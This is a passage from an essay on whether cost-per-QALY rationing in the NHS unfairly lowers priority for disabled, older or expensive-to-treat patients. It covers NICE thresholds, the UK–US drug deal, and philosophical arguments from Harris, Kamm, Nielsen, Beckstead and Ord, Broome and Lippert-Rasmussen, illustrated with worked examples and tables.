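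*Will the UK–US pharmaceuticals deal really cause 229,000 excess deaths?* objects that the calculation gives no value to the medicines the money will buy. It also questions whether the NHS would cut care of average value when it could look for its least useful services. As a warning against the method, the paper applies it to recent pay rises for resident doctors in England and gets an estimate of 110,000 to 130,000 deaths.

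The comparison with pay is less damaging than they suppose. Pay rises do use money that could have gone to other care, and someone who takes opportunity cost seriously can accept that they need justifying too. The missing benefits are a more serious problem, but Cross and colleagues have left out little if most of the money goes on higher prices for medicines the NHS would have bought anyway. NICE's estimate of three to five extra medicines a year suggests this is likely.

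But that estimate may miss medicines that companies now launch late in Britain or never submit to NICE. The Pharmaceutical Journal's *NICE cost-effectiveness thresholds increased as UK strikes trade deal with United States* (2025) cites the journal's own finding that companies had been abandoning a growing share of appraisals, probably in part because of the threshold. The higher prices could bring some of these medicines back, and the 229,000 figure does not include the patients they would help.

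Better figures may exist, because the Department has assessed the deal's effects but has not published the results. In September 2026 the chairs of six parliamentary committees asked the National Audit Office to investigate. According to pharmaphorum's *MPs seek probe into UK-US pharma deal's impact on NHS* (2026), the government puts the cost at about £1 billion over the current spending period and has given no total for later years.

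A higher threshold may or may not help disabled patients. It could lead to funding for a treatment like Deepak's. But Cross and colleagues expect the diversion of money to cause deaths mainly among people with heart, lung and digestive diseases and cancer, and to lower the quality of life of people with neurological, musculoskeletal and mental health conditions. Many of these people are also disabled or chronically ill. Naci and colleagues similarly point out that when NICE gives priority to patients with great unmet need, the patients who lose out may have needs just as great.

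### Ultra-rare diseases

NICE evaluates some medicines for ultra-rare diseases in a separate programme, with a threshold of £100,000 to £300,000 per QALY. The 2026 increase did not change this range. The ministers' new power also covers this programme, but NICE says it knows of no government proposal to change the range.

The table shows how many QALYs other patients lose for each QALY gained when the NHS pays the full amount in the left-hand column. The other columns use three assumptions about what a QALY costs in existing services.

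| Paid per QALY gained | If existing services need £13,000 per QALY | If they need £15,000 | If they need £30,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| £25,000 | 1.9 | 1.7 | 0.8 |
| £35,000 | 2.7 | 2.3 | 1.2 |
| £100,000 | 7.7 | 6.7 | 3.3 |
| £300,000 | 23.1 | 20.0 | 10.0 |

In the top row, whether the population gains or loses health depends on the opportunity cost, which is uncertain. That uncertainty hardly matters in the bottom two rows. Under any of these assumptions, funding a medicine at £100,000 per QALY makes other patients lose several times as much health as the medicine provides.

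NICE allows the higher range because it is difficult to develop medicines and gather evidence when there are very few patients. These patients may benefit from a good medicine as much as anyone else, but its cost is shared among fewer people. By paying more for them, NICE concedes that a high cost per QALY is not always enough reason to refuse someone treatment. It makes smaller concessions for the most severe illnesses, through a severity weight, and for health inequalities, as in its decision on gene editing for sickle cell disease.

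The concession does not cover everyone whose care is expensive. Ines has a rare blood condition, but the treatment she needs is an ordinary liver transplant, so the ultra-rare programme would not help her. A medicine for a disease slightly too common for the programme also has to meet the standard threshold, which allows only a small fraction of the price the programme would. Respondents to the government's consultation called this gap a "cliff edge".

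Whether the exception should extend further depends on the reason for it. If the reason is that it is unfair for patients to go without treatment because of a cost they cannot help, it applies to Ines too. If the reason is to reward companies for developing medicines that few people will buy, it has less to do with fairness to patients. That reason would not justify extending the exception to someone on a ventilator, whose high background cost is mostly for nursing and equipment that already exist.

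## Six ways disability can lower a patient's priority, and how often it does

Paraplegia lowered the quality weight of Deepak's years, and Ines's blood condition made her operation more expensive. The philosopher Dan Brock distinguished six ways a disability can count against a patient when a payer goes by cost per QALY, and four of them make the counted benefit smaller.

### The six routes

The simplest way disability can lower a patient's priority is by shortening their life expectancy. Suppose two women need a heart operation that costs £200,000. One would live for 20 years afterwards, and the other, who has a progressive lung disease, would live for five. Even if every year counts as a full QALY, the operation costs £10,000 per QALY for the first woman and £40,000 for the second.

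A disability can also lower quality of life after a rescue, as Deepak's does. *A principled approach to non-discrimination in cost-effectiveness* describes an illness that lowers everyone's quality of life by a fifth, and a new treatment that raises the chance of surviving it from 10 per cent to 100 per cent. People who had a quality-of-life weight of 1 before the illness now have 0.8, so they gain 0.9 × 0.8, or 0.72 QALYs, from the treatment. People who already had a disability and a weight of 0.5 now have 0.4, so they gain only 0.36. The treatment saves as many lives in each group, but saving people who were already disabled counts for half as much.

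A disability can make a treatment less effective. A new knee might raise most patients' quality weight from 0.6 to 0.8 for 15 years, a gain of 3 QALYs. A patient whose muscles are too weak for the exercises after surgery might reach only 0.7 and gain 1.5 QALYs. If the operation costs £9,000, it costs £3,000 per QALY for most patients and £6,000 per QALY for this one.

A treatment can also create a disability. Suppose two cancers are both fatal without surgery. Surgeons can remove the first without lasting harm, but to remove the second they have to take out the patient's voice box. If both groups live another 20 years, and a year without a voice box counts as 0.8 QALYs, the first operation brings 20 QALYs and the second brings 16. Unlike Deepak, the patients with the second cancer are not disabled when the payer decides. They get lower priority because of a disability they will have only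 if they are treated.

A disability can lower a patient's priority by making treatment more expensive, even when the patient would gain as much as anyone else. Most people can stay awake for cataract surgery, but a man with involuntary movements may need a general anaesthetic and a night in hospital, although he will see just as well afterwards.

The last way is through lower economic productivity. Some analysts count the wages a patient can earn after treatment, usually by subtracting them from the cost. Suppose a treatment costs £200,000 and brings five QALYs. If it lets a patient return to a job paying £30,000 a year for five years, the net cost is £50,000, or £10,000 per QALY. For someone whose disability keeps them out of work, it is £40,000 per QALY. The treatment itself costs the same for both patients, but the analysis counts a benefit to the economy as a reduction in cost. NICE's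 standard method leaves out wages because it counts only costs to the NHS and to publicly funded social care (Paulden and Culyer, 2010, *Does cost-effectiveness analysis discriminate against patients with short life expectancy?*).

The table shows what each route changes and whether giving every year of life a weight of 1, the most obvious fix, would remove the disadvantage.

| What counts against the patient | What it changes | Would a weight of 1 for every year remove it? |
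|---|---|---|
| Shorter life expectancy | Benefit | No |
| Lower quality of life after rescue | Benefit | Yes |
| Treatment works less well | Benefit | Not if it adds fewer years |
| Treatment leaves a disability | Benefit | Yes |
| Treatment costs more | Cost | No |
| Lower earnings | Cost, if analysts subtract wages from it | No |

Besides Ines, the fix fails to help some patients who get lower priority because treatment benefits them less, such as the woman with lung disease.

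The public may not care much which of these reasons a payer gives. *The Moral Justifications of Disability Discrimination in Health Care Allocation* (Albertsen, Hallsson and Nielsen, 2025) surveyed 1,100 people in the UK about Adam and Bob, who equally need cataract surgery. Bob also has arthritis, and the hospital operates only on Adam because treating Bob is less cost-effective. Most respondents then read one of five further reasons: that people with arthritis die sooner, have a lower quality of life, contribute less to the economy, benefit less from the surgery or cost more to operate on. The rest read no further reason. On average, every group judged the decision wrong, with scores between 5.5 and 5.8 on a seven-point scale, and the differences between groups were not statistically significant.

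But the experiment was not well suited to finding such differences. Every respondent had already read that arthritis shortens life, lowers its quality and makes people less employable. Cataract surgery is also cheap, so turning Bob away saves little. People might distinguish more carefully between the reasons if treating Bob meant two other patients would go blind.

### When a shorter life changes the decision

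A higher cost per QALY makes no difference to a patient if the treatment is still below the threshold. At £6,000 per QALY, a new knee is far below NICE's threshold, so the patient with weak muscles can have one too. The higher cost does matter for the heart operation, which costs £10,000 per QALY for one woman, below NICE's range of £25,000 to £35,000, and £40,000 for the other, above it.

John Harris claimed that QALYs always favour people with longer to live. Paulden and Culyer show that this is wrong by comparing two groups of patients who differ only in life expectancy. Up to the year in which the shorter-lived patients die, a treatment has the same costs and benefits in both groups. Call the extra cost in those years C₁ and the extra QALYs Q₁. Call the extra cost and QALYs in the later years, which only the longer-lived patients reach, C₂ and Q₂. A payer with a threshold of *k* will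 accept the treatment for the longer-lived patients and refuse it for the others if

(C₁ + C₂) ÷ (Q₁ + Q₂) < *k* < C₁ ÷ Q₁

This can happen only if C₂ ÷ Q₂ is lower than C₁ ÷ Q₁, meaning the later years provide health more cheaply than the earlier ones. They do in the case of the heart operation, because the whole cost comes at the start. The healthier woman's last 15 years add no cost, so C₂ is zero.

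The treatment could be a drug instead of an operation, costing £20,000 a year and adding one QALY a year. Five years of it would cost £100,000 and 20 years would cost £400,000, so the cost per QALY would be £20,000 for both women. If the drug gradually stopped working while its price stayed the same, the woman with longer to live would have the higher cost per QALY.

Paulden and Culyer therefore expect shorter-lived patients to be at a disadvantage mainly with surgery and some kinds of prevention, where the payer spends early and the benefit comes later. They think this is less likely with long-term care for diabetes or rheumatoid arthritis. Their model isolates the effect of life expectancy, but real patients with less time to live often have other illnesses that make treatment less effective or more expensive.

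### Treatments or patients

The woman with lung disease is at risk only if the payer considers her separately, and agencies seldom do that. Defenders of the method, such as the philosopher Greg Bognar, reply to critics that it ranks treatments, not people. An agency normally compares a new treatment with the existing one for the same condition. As Nielsen points out, it also relies on averages from large datasets, which don't directly track differences between disabled and non-disabled patients. According to Nielsen, Bognar thinks the critics have shown only that someone could use the method to discriminate, and have wrongly concluded that agencies do.

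Averaging across patients can protect someone like Deepak. If the transplant costs £300,000 and the threshold is £25,000 per QALY, the transplant fails when he is assessed alone. But if one transplant patient in a hundred has paraplegia and the rest are like Valentina, the average gain is 0.99 × 20 + 0.01 × 11 = 19.91 QALYs. The transplant then costs about £15,070 per QALY and passes for everyone.

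This protection disappears if most people with the disease are disabled. If nine in ten had paraplegia, the average gain would be 11.9 QALYs and the cost about £25,200 per QALY. The payer would refuse the transplant to everyone with the disease, including the one in ten who are otherwise healthy.

Lippert-Rasmussen doubts the reply partly for this reason. If the treatments that pass mainly help young and able-bodied people, older and disabled people can lose out even though nobody has ranked patients. He gives the examples of arthritis and osteoporosis, which are much more common in old age, so their treatments are likely to bring fewer QALYs than treatments for comparable diseases of the young.

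He also doubts the principle behind the method. A payer chooses treatments by cost per QALY because it wants the most health for its money, and that is just as good a reason to choose patients the same way. If turning Deepak away would be wrong, an agency that never does so avoids that wrong only by applying its own principle inconsistently. This is a serious problem for anyone who thinks a health service should always maximise QALYs. An agency can answer it more easily, because it may treat QALYs as one consideration among several. It could also have good reasons to choose only between treatments, such as sparing doctors from rating their own patients' lives.

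In practice, agencies sometimes distinguish between patients. Paulden and Culyer note that NICE often looks separately at subgroups that differ in age, sex or severity of disease, and sometimes recommends a treatment for one subgroup and not another. Some American states went further during the Covid-19 pandemic. Albertsen and colleagues cite guidelines in Alabama that called for hospitals to withhold ventilators from people with severe intellectual disability or moderate to severe dementia, and a recommendation in Utah to exclude patients with advanced neuromuscular disease. These blanket exclusions are cruder than a QALY calculation, which would at least take into account how much a patient stood to gain, but they show that officials will rank patients when a shortage is bad enough.

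In *Cost-Effectiveness Analysis and Disability Discrimination* (2020), Bognar dismisses most of the alleged examples as misunderstandings or as differences that are not unjust, but accepts that the method may disadvantage disabled people in one case. None of the accounts of wrongful discrimination that Bognar considers can explain what would be wrong with that disadvantage.

### Patients with more to gain

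When an agency does divide patients into groups, the older or sicker group may get higher priority. Michael Rawlins and Andrew Dillon, who then ran NICE, gave osteoporosis as an example in their reply to Harris, *NICE discrimination* (2005). According to Lippert-Rasmussen, they argued that treating people who already have the disease is better value at 70 than at 50, because older patients have a higher risk of complications.

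Suppose, for example, that a £500 course of treatment halves the risk of a fracture, which is 2 per cent at age 50 and 10 per cent at 70, and that each fracture loses the patient 0.5 QALYs. Treating 100 people costs £50,000. Among 50-year-olds this prevents one fracture, at £100,000 per QALY. Among 70-year-olds it prevents five, at £20,000 per QALY. Treatment is better value at 70, even though older patients have fewer years left, because their risk of fracture is higher.

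NICE's draft guidance on preventing further fractures, the *Appraisal consultation document*, gave older women easier access to the standard drugs. It recommended them without a bone scan for women of 75 and over. Women aged 65 to 74 needed a scan to confirm that they had osteoporosis. Women under 65 needed either very low bone density or confirmed osteoporosis plus another risk factor.

Other studies have found the same pattern. *Cost-effectiveness of Screening for Osteoporosis in Older Men* found that screening men with a history of falls became better value with age and saved money from age 77. In a Chinese model, *Cost‐Effectiveness of Fracture Prevention in Postmenopausal Women With Early Breast Cancer*, every strategy was better value when it started later, across starting ages from 60 to 79.

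The younger group's disadvantage can also disappear when a treatment meets the cost-effectiveness threshold for everyone, because it no longer matters which group is better value. *Cost-effective but clinically inappropriate* criticizes later NICE guidance under which every woman of 50 or over would qualify for the standard tablets.

Osteoporosis therefore supports both sides. Among people with the disease, treating 70-year-olds is better value than treating 50-year-olds. But osteoporosis drugs overall may bring fewer QALYs than a treatment for something that mainly kills people in their thirties, which would put older people at a disadvantage.

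Lippert-Rasmussen generalizes the point with an imaginary population, half of it disabled. Disabled people live 50 years at a weight of 0.4, and everyone else lives 70 years at 0.9. The health service can spend its whole budget on either group. If it treats the disabled half, they will live 70 years at 0.8 and gain 36 QALYs each (50 × 0.4 plus 20 × 0.8). If it treats the others, they will live 80 years at 0.95 and gain 13 QALYs each (70 × 0.05 plus 10 × 0.95). The method therefore favours disabled people, although even after treatment their lives would be worse than those of the untreated half.

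Lippert-Rasmussen uses the example to argue against Brock's suggestion that the method treats disabled lives as worth less. A payer who follows the method compares how much each group would gain, and a group with a low starting point can gain a lot.

However, the example depends on the treatment removing much of the disability. If the treatment still extended disabled people's lives from 50 to 70 years but left their weight at 0.4, each of them would gain 20 × 0.4, or 8 QALYs. The money would then go to the others, who gain 13, even though the treatment offered disabled people twice as many extra years.

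### Eleven published analyses

Ma, Neumann and colleagues (2026), in *Do QALY-based CEAs discriminate against disabled patients?*, looked for evidence of how disabled patients fare in published research. They first compared the QALYs that disabled and non-disabled patients would gain in five theoretical scenarios, in which a treatment affected survival or quality of life differently. The difference in QALYs gained depended on how much the treatment changed each group's length and quality of life, and they found no systematic bias against disabled patients.

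They then searched the Tufts CEA Registry, a database of published cost-effectiveness analyses, for studies of rheumatoid arthritis, type 2 diabetes and chronic kidney disease that matched their scenarios. In 9 of 11 analyses, the disabled subgroup did better, meaning it gained more QALYs, had a lower cost per QALY, or had a treatment that was both more effective and cheaper than the alternative.

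The likely explanation is that more disabled patients can gain more from treatment, which is also why Yin came ahead of Sam. Suppose a drug for rheumatoid arthritis costs £6,000 a year. It raises the weight of a severely disabled patient from 0.4 to 0.7 and that of a mildly affected patient from 0.8 to 0.9. The cost per QALY is £20,000 for the severely disabled patient and £60,000 for the other. A payer that could afford the drug for only some patients would start with the most disabled.

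This is good evidence that QALYs don't always work against disabled people, but much weaker evidence of how often they do. Eleven analyses of three diseases are a small sample, and the choice of diseases probably made a disadvantage less likely to appear. All three can cause disability, so treating the disease may also reduce the disability or stop it getting worse. Two of them, diabetes and rheumatoid arthritis, are also the diseases that Paulden and Culyer had named as unlikely to put shorter-lived patients at a disadvantage.

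The strongest objection concerns patients like Deepak, whose lives a treatment would save without changing their disability. Nine favourable results do not answer it, because they come from diseases where treatment can improve the disability. Results can also be very different when a disability is permanent. In a model of Duchenne muscular dystrophy, *Discriminatory Properties of the Quality Adjusted Life Year Based Cost Effectiveness Analyses* found that the highest price a payer would accept was 98 per cent lower for patients at a more disabled stage, although the treatment delayed progression and death equally.

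The count of nine also combines benefit with cost. A subgroup that gains more QALYs can still have a higher cost per QALY if its care is expensive enough. A transplant costs £300,000 for Valentina and £480,000 for Ines, because Ines has a blood condition. Valentina gains 20 QALYs, at £15,000 each. If Ines gained 22, she would benefit more than Valentina, but each QALY would cost about £21,800. Ma and colleagues treat either more QALYs or a lower cost per QALY as a favourable result, so the total of nine does not show how often a subgroup gained more QALYs but had a higher cost per QALY.

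Researchers could get a better estimate by taking the treatments an agency refused or restricted, recalculating each one's cost-effectiveness as if the patients had no other disability and none of the extra costs it causes, and counting how many would then have met the threshold. For NICE, the number of outright refusals would be small. But the estimate would also have to include medicines that companies never submitted because they expected a refusal, and for those there is no decision to recalculate.

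## Whether the lower priority is unjust

Suppose the surveys are right, and a year with paraplegia is worth 0.55 of a year in full health to Deepak himself. Nobody can then object that outsiders underrate his life, but people still disagree about whether his smaller benefit is a good enough reason to save Valentina and let him die. Philosophers have mostly debated this as if all treatments cost the same. Ines's case helps test whether their arguments also apply to cost, because she gains as much as Valentina but her treatment costs nearly twice as much.

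### An equal wish to live

Harris (1987), in *QALYfying the value of life*, grants that people would rather have a short healthy life than a longer one in severe discomfort. If so, the treatment that brings more QALYs is the better one for any given patient. But a patient who accepts this about their own treatment hasn't agreed that someone with more QALYs to gain should live in their place. Harris thinks the value of a life is mainly its value to the person living it. If Deepak and Valentina want equally to go on living, but she has more QALYs to gain, a payer who ranks them by QALYs gives his wish less weight than hers.

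Harris imagines six patients who would each live one more year with treatment. A seventh, George, would live seven more years, but his operation costs five times as much as each of theirs. The money for his operation would buy seven QALYs, or five if it were spent on saving five of the others, so George comes first under the QALY method. Harris thinks a health service should save as many lives as it can, not as many life-years, and should choose between patients without favouring longer or healthier lives.

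In a reply printed with the paper, the economist Alan Williams, a leading advocate of QALYs, held that a given improvement in health is equally valuable whoever gets it, and that a patient should have it unless it prevents a greater improvement for someone else. Chappell (2015), in *Against “Saving Lives”*, uses one of Harris's own examples against him. A parent has one dose of a drug and two children with the same disease, which is killing one and making the other uncomfortable. A parent who tossed a coin would not be showing them equal concern. Chappell applies the same reasoning to two patients who will both die without treatment. Both would lose everything, but someone who would have lived another 20 years loses more than someone who would have lived another five, so treating the losses as equal gives the second patient's interests too much weight.

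Frances Kamm's point about limited options is a good answer to this. Someone who can have only half of a good may reasonably spend or suffer as much to get it as they would for the whole, and might still risk that half for a chance of the whole. Deepak could therefore risk his life for a cure for his paraplegia, which would show that he thinks it makes his life worse, and still have as much reason as Valentina to want to stay alive. Chappell measures an interest by the size of the benefit, while Kamm measures it by how much reason the patient has to want the benefit when the alternative is death.

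Harris also objects that people whose conditions happen to be cheap to treat will always come before people whose conditions are expensive to treat. He compares health care with the courts, which owe everyone a fair trial whatever it costs. But his own rule doesn't protect Ines once the budget is fixed. A payer with £440,000 could save either Ines or two patients like Valentina, and would choose the two if it were trying to save the most lives. George would lose out in the same way, although the QALY method favours him.

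Harris would say the budget should not be fixed. He wants governments to take money from less important spending, including defence, before they let anyone die for lack of funding. This is a reasonable demand in a rich country, but some public spending outside health care also saves lives, and no budget is large enough to pay for everything that might postpone a death. Chappell compares benefits per unit of a scarce resource, so on his view Ines's lower priority is no more unfair than Deepak's.

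### A shorter life and a worse one

Harris holds that neither the quality nor the length of the life a patient stands to gain should count. Kamm's point about limited options seems to lead to the same conclusion, because someone who can have only five more years may want them as badly as another person wants ten. Yet many people who would refuse to rank Deepak below Valentina would give a heart to a patient who will live 20 years with it before one who will live two. Nielsen defends treating these two cases differently.

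Kamm argues that ranking patients by quality of life treats them differently because of the kind of people they are, while ranking them by length of life does not, since any kind of person can live for a longer or shorter time. Nielsen objects that Kamm doesn't make clear which characteristics a payer must ignore, or why disability is one of them.

Nielsen argues instead that a payer's reasons must be acceptable from every patient's point of view. Even someone who knew all of Deepak's preferences would have no authority to decide how much paraplegia reduces his interest in living. But people can agree, whatever their plans, that more time alive is better for the person who gets it. Nielsen compares two children who equally want to play the piano. If one could play for ten more years and the other for one, the first should get the piano, and it makes little difference which of them plays better.

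This argument is harder to accept when the payer has to choose between Yin's paraplegia and Sam's ankle. A payer who puts Yin first has judged how much worse paraplegia makes a life, and must be able to defend that judgement to Sam. If it can, it is hard to see why it lacks the authority to use the same judgement when Deepak needs a liver. Nielsen accepts that disabilities can be bad for people, and denies only that anyone can say how this affects their interest in staying alive. Deepak could die because of a quality weight, while Sam would be left with a bad ankle. That difference justifies more caution about quality weights in life-and-death decisions, but it doesn't show that they are irrelevant.

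Nielsen's distinction does not help Ines. He assumes from the start that a health service should, other things being equal, get as much benefit as it can from its resources.

### Double jeopardy and non-linkage

Harris objects that the QALY method puts patients in double jeopardy by making an earlier misfortune count against them again. Kamm's more general principle of non-linkage is that one misfortune should not make a person less eligible for help with another, unrelated one. On this principle, Deepak's paraplegia should not affect his place in the queue, because it has nothing to do with his liver.

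Dan Brock took the complaint seriously but worried that in other fields people reject non-linkage, the idea that one undeserved disadvantage should not lead to another. Universities turn down applicants who went to bad schools through no fault of their own and so are not ready for the course. Few people think a university must ignore their lack of preparation.

The comparison fits some patients better than others. An applicant who can't follow the lectures will get little from a university place, just as a patient whose muscles are too weak for the exercises will get less from a new knee. But Deepak's transplant would work as well as Valentina's, since each would live another 20 years. Brock's example might therefore not refute the narrower principle that an unrelated misfortune should not count against a patient if the treatment works as well despite it. A defender of QALYs would reply that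 a transplant is supposed to provide good years and not just years, which returns the argument to Chappell's disagreement with Kamm.

In a related argument, the legal philosopher Deborah Hellman suggests that indirect discrimination is wrong because it compounds an earlier injustice. Lippert-Rasmussen objects that this can't explain what would be wrong with giving older people low priority, because growing old is neither an injustice nor a misfortune. He also doubts that there is a duty not to compound injustice. If a man has suffered one unjust disadvantage but is unjustly privileged overall, a policy that adds to the disadvantage may still leave him with more than his fair share, and Lippert-Rasmussen sees nothing unjust in that. He suspects that the duty seems plausible only because compounding a disadvantage nearly always leaves a badly off person worse off overall. If he is right, the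 better principle is to give extra weight to people who are badly off, whatever the cause.

Unlike Nielsen's argument, non-linkage helps Ines. Her blood condition is unrelated to her liver failure and is the only reason her operation costs more. A payer who refused her because of that extra cost would let one misfortune disqualify her from help with another. But the principle doesn't protect someone whose only illness is a rare disease that needs a very expensive drug. That patient may also die because of cost, but the cost doesn't come from a second misfortune.

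### Choosing without knowing which patient you are

Peter Singer, John McKie, Helga Kuhse and Jeff Richardson answered the charge of double jeopardy with a thought experiment adapted from the philosopher John Rawls. In it, people choose the rules for allocating health care from behind a "veil of ignorance", where they care only about their own interests but don't know which patient they will be. Singer and his colleagues argue that these people would choose to save the patient who has most to gain, and that a rule that does this is therefore not unjust.

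Someone behind the veil has an even chance of being Valentina or Deepak. The table shows what they can expect from three rules.

| Rule | Chance of 20 years in full health | Chance of 20 years with paraplegia | Chance of dying now | Average QALYs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Save Valentina | 50% | 0 | 50% | 10 |
| Save Deepak | 0 | 50% | 50% | 5.5 |
| Toss a coin | 25% | 25% | 50% | 7.75 |

The risk of death is the same under every rule. Saving Valentina gives the survivor the best life, so it seems the obvious choice. Pomona College's *QALYs and the original position*, notes for a philosophy course, contains a similar calculation for Otto and Richard, two heart patients in the article by Singer and his colleagues. With a transplant, Otto would live 20 years and Richard 38. Giving Richard the heart yields an average of 19 years per patient, and tossing a coin yields 14.5.

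Harris replied that someone who doesn't know which patient they are has no reason to prefer saving one to saving the other. The table shows that this is a mistake, because people can prefer a rule without knowing whether it will save them. His better reply was that people choosing this way might also accept slavery if they thought the gamble worth taking. So a rule that people would choose out of self-interest may not be just, even if they chose it without knowing who they would be.

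John and colleagues question whether the choice is as obvious as it looks. They point out that the chooser will live one patient's whole life, not just the part after the transplant. In their example, both patients are 40 and will live another 40 years if treated. One has always been in full health, and the other has always had a quality weight of 0.55. The totals below are QALYs over a whole life.

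| Rule | If you are the healthy patient | If you are the disabled patient | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Save the healthy patient | 80 | 22 | 51 |
| Save the disabled patient | 40 | 44 | 42 |
| Toss a coin | 80 or 40 | 44 or 22 | 46.5 |

Saving the healthy patient still gives the highest average, but then whoever has the worse life also has the shorter one. Rawls thought that people choosing the basic rules of a society should make the worst outcome as good as possible. That rule would favor saving the disabled patient, because the worst outcome would then be 40 QALYs instead of 22. This supports giving the disabled patient priority rather than the equal chances that Harris wanted.

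A chooser has to be quite cautious to save the disabled patient. The transplant doubles the lifetime total of whoever gets it, from 40 to 80 or from 22 to 44, so even someone cautious enough to regard every doubling as equally good would have no preference between the two. The argument also depends on how long the disability has lasted. If the second patient became disabled only on the day of the decision, both patients have had 40 good years. Saving the healthy patient then gives totals of 80 and 40, and saving the disabled patient gives 62 and 40. The worst outcome is the same, so even the most cautious chooser would have no reason to save the disabled patient.

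John and colleagues also doubt that a thought experiment meant for choosing the basic structure of society is suitable for setting priorities in a health service. Even if it is, it supports QALYs only for someone who already thinks a rational person should maximise the average result.

Suppose a chooser will be one of three patients, Ines or either of two like Valentina, but doesn't know which, and there is £440,000 to spend. The chooser has a two in three chance of living if the payer saves the two cheaper patients and a one in three chance if it saves Ines, so they have reason to prefer saving the two. Caution gives them no reason to prefer saving Ines, because the worst outcome is an early death either way.

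An expensive patient has a stronger claim to treatment when the other patients have less to lose. Harris cites a 1986 BBC programme which calculated that £200,000 would produce 10 QALYs if spent on kidney dialysis and 266 if spent on hip replacements. The notes from Pomona College point out that someone who followed Rawls would pay for the dialysis, because dying is worse than living with an arthritic hip.

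### Alice and Beth

Beckstead and Ord defend the QALY method by arguing that every alternative also has a consequence that is hard to accept. In their example, Alice and Beth are both 20 and were perfectly healthy until they caught a disease that will soon kill them. The payer can treat only one of them, and all three possible treatments cost the same. The last column gives a year of blindness a weight of 0.5, a weight they describe as common.

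| Option | Who lives | Outcome | QALYs |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | Alice | 45 years, blind | 22.5 |
| Y | Beth | 60 years, blind | 30 |
| Z | Beth | 35 years, full health | 35 |

After much thought, Beth strongly prefers Z to Y. Beckstead and Ord compare the options in pairs. Y seems better than X, because Beth would live 15 years longer than Alice in the same condition. Z seems better than Y, because the choice affects only Beth and she prefers Z. But someone who refuses to count disability against a patient must prefer X to Z, because Alice would live ten years longer than Beth and the only advantage of Z is that Beth would not be blind. These preferences are circular. A payer who held them could pay a penny for each switch, from X to Y, Y to Z and Z back to X, and end up where it started with less money.

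To avoid the circle, a payer has to give up one of the three judgements. Beckstead and Ord think people are most likely either to accept some discrimination against disabled patients or to put up with the circle. They also consider a rights-based solution, in which the patient who could gain the most years gets the right to treatment and then chooses freely. Beth would qualify because of Y and then choose Z. But suppose the vial containing Y breaks just before the doctor injects Beth with Z. The doctor would have to stop and treat Alice instead, although nobody was going to use Y.

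John and colleagues reject two of the steps. They think a payer may sometimes give one person a smaller benefit instead of giving another a larger one, for example when the first person is worse off. They also deny that Beth has a right to whichever scarce treatment she likes best. The first objection is weak here, because Alice and Beth have been equally well off until now. The second is more plausible, although a doctor who insisted on Y when Z cost the same would make Beth worse off without helping anyone.

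Davies argues in *Bursting Bubbles?* that Beckstead and Ord have misdiagnosed the problem, which he thinks comes from a conflict between patients' preferences and any official measure of benefit. He shows that QALYs can produce it too. Chris could live 60 years blind. Don could live either 55 years blind or 35 years in full health. If a year of blindness counts as 0.5 QALYs, Chris would gain 30 QALYs, and Don would gain 27.5 from the longer life or 35 from the shorter one. The QALY method therefore ranks Don's shorter life above Chris's treatment, and Chris's treatment above Don's longer life. But Don, unlike Beth, prefers the longer life to the shorter one, so the rankings form a cycle.

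A payer could avoid this by considering only the treatments that patients would choose. It would then compare Alice's 45 years with Beth's 35 and, if it ignored disability, treat Alice. But Beth could then save her life by pretending to prefer Y. This solution has the same drawback whether or not the payer uses quality weights. The circle may be less common under QALYs, because the weights reflect what most people prefer, and Don's preference is unusual. Even so, Davies's case removes most of the reason to think that consistency requires discrimination against disabled patients.

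The argument does not apply to Ines, because Beckstead and Ord hold costs equal. Someone could accept everything they say about Alice and Beth and still think it unjust to refuse Ines because of the extra £180,000 she would cost.

### Chances in proportion to claims

A payer could also give both patients a chance. The philosopher John Broome holds that fairness requires satisfying people's claims in proportion to their strength. Nobody can divide a liver that way, so Broome proposes a weighted lottery instead (Sharadin 2016, *Fairness and the Strengths of Agents’ Claims*). Brock has also argued for proportional chances.

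If the strength of a claim depended on QALYs, a weighted lottery would give Valentina, who would gain 20, a 65 per cent chance of the liver and Deepak, who would gain 11, 35 per cent. This lottery would produce 16.8 QALYs on average, compared with 20 if Valentina always won and 15.5 if the doctor tossed a coin. Giving Deepak a chance would therefore lose about three QALYs on average. Someone who agreed with Kamm would say that his claim is as strong as Valentina's and that a coin toss is the fair lottery.

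Those two answers show how much depends on measuring claims. Kirkpatrick and Eastwood (2014), in *Broome's Theory of Fairness and the Problem of Quantifying the Strengths*, object that the weights for such a lottery can hardly be calculated. *Disability and Health Care Rationing* reports an argument by Paul Menzel that a patient with a serious condition has already lost a natural lottery, so there is no need to hold another. But it would be strange to deny Deepak a chance because he has been unlucky before, since that is what critics call double jeopardy.

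Brock accepts a limit on fair chances. He thinks a patient who would survive only very briefly has little claim to a scarce treatment. Few people would toss a coin between someone who would live another 40 years and someone who would live another week. Harris similarly thinks a few extra hours or days may not be worth having, but he leaves that decision to the patient, who might need the time to say goodbye or put their affairs in order.

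This limit is awkward for anyone who thinks the size of the benefit is irrelevant, because they would need to explain why a week counts for less than 40 years but ten years does not count for less than 20. One answer is a strictly proportional lottery, which would give the patient with a week to live about one chance in 2,000. Another is to treat all claims as equal above some minimum survival time, but then a few days' difference could decide whether someone has a real chance. Deepak, with 20 years to live, would be well above any sensible minimum.

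Proportional fairness supports a complaint about cost. The strength of Ines's claim depends on what she stands to lose, and she stands to lose as much as Valentina does. A payer with £440,000 who always saved two cheaper patients would give Ines no chance. A coin toss between her and the pair would give all three an even chance, but it would save an average of 1.5 lives instead of two. Someone who cares about both fairness and lives still has to decide whether giving Ines her chance is worth saving half a life fewer on average.

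Lotteries also have a practical limit. Beckstead and Ord find it hard to believe that a government should draw lots to decide which research to fund or which doctors to hire. A lottery is easier to imagine in a hospital with one liver and two patients than in an agency deciding whether the whole country gets a drug.

### Bad converters

Lippert-Rasmussen sets out the problem as three claims that cannot all be true, which he calls the Healthcare Trilemma: rationing is justified only if it does not discriminate against older or disabled people, it is justified only if it is cost-effective, and cost-effective rationing does discriminate against them.

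Lippert-Rasmussen's solution relies on distinguishing the neutral sense of "discriminate" from the moral sense. In the neutral sense, the first claim is false, because such discrimination is not always unjust. In the moral sense, the third claim is false, because cost-effective rationing can avoid such discrimination. He considers several accounts of wrongful discrimination and finds none under which it is both unjust and unavoidable in cost-effective rationing.

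His main argument concerns bad converters, people who turn a given amount of health care into less health than others would. A cost-effective payer gives them low priority whether or not they are disabled. In the imaginary population described earlier, the bad converters were the people without disabilities. He concludes that bad converters get low priority because they convert poorly, not because they are disabled.

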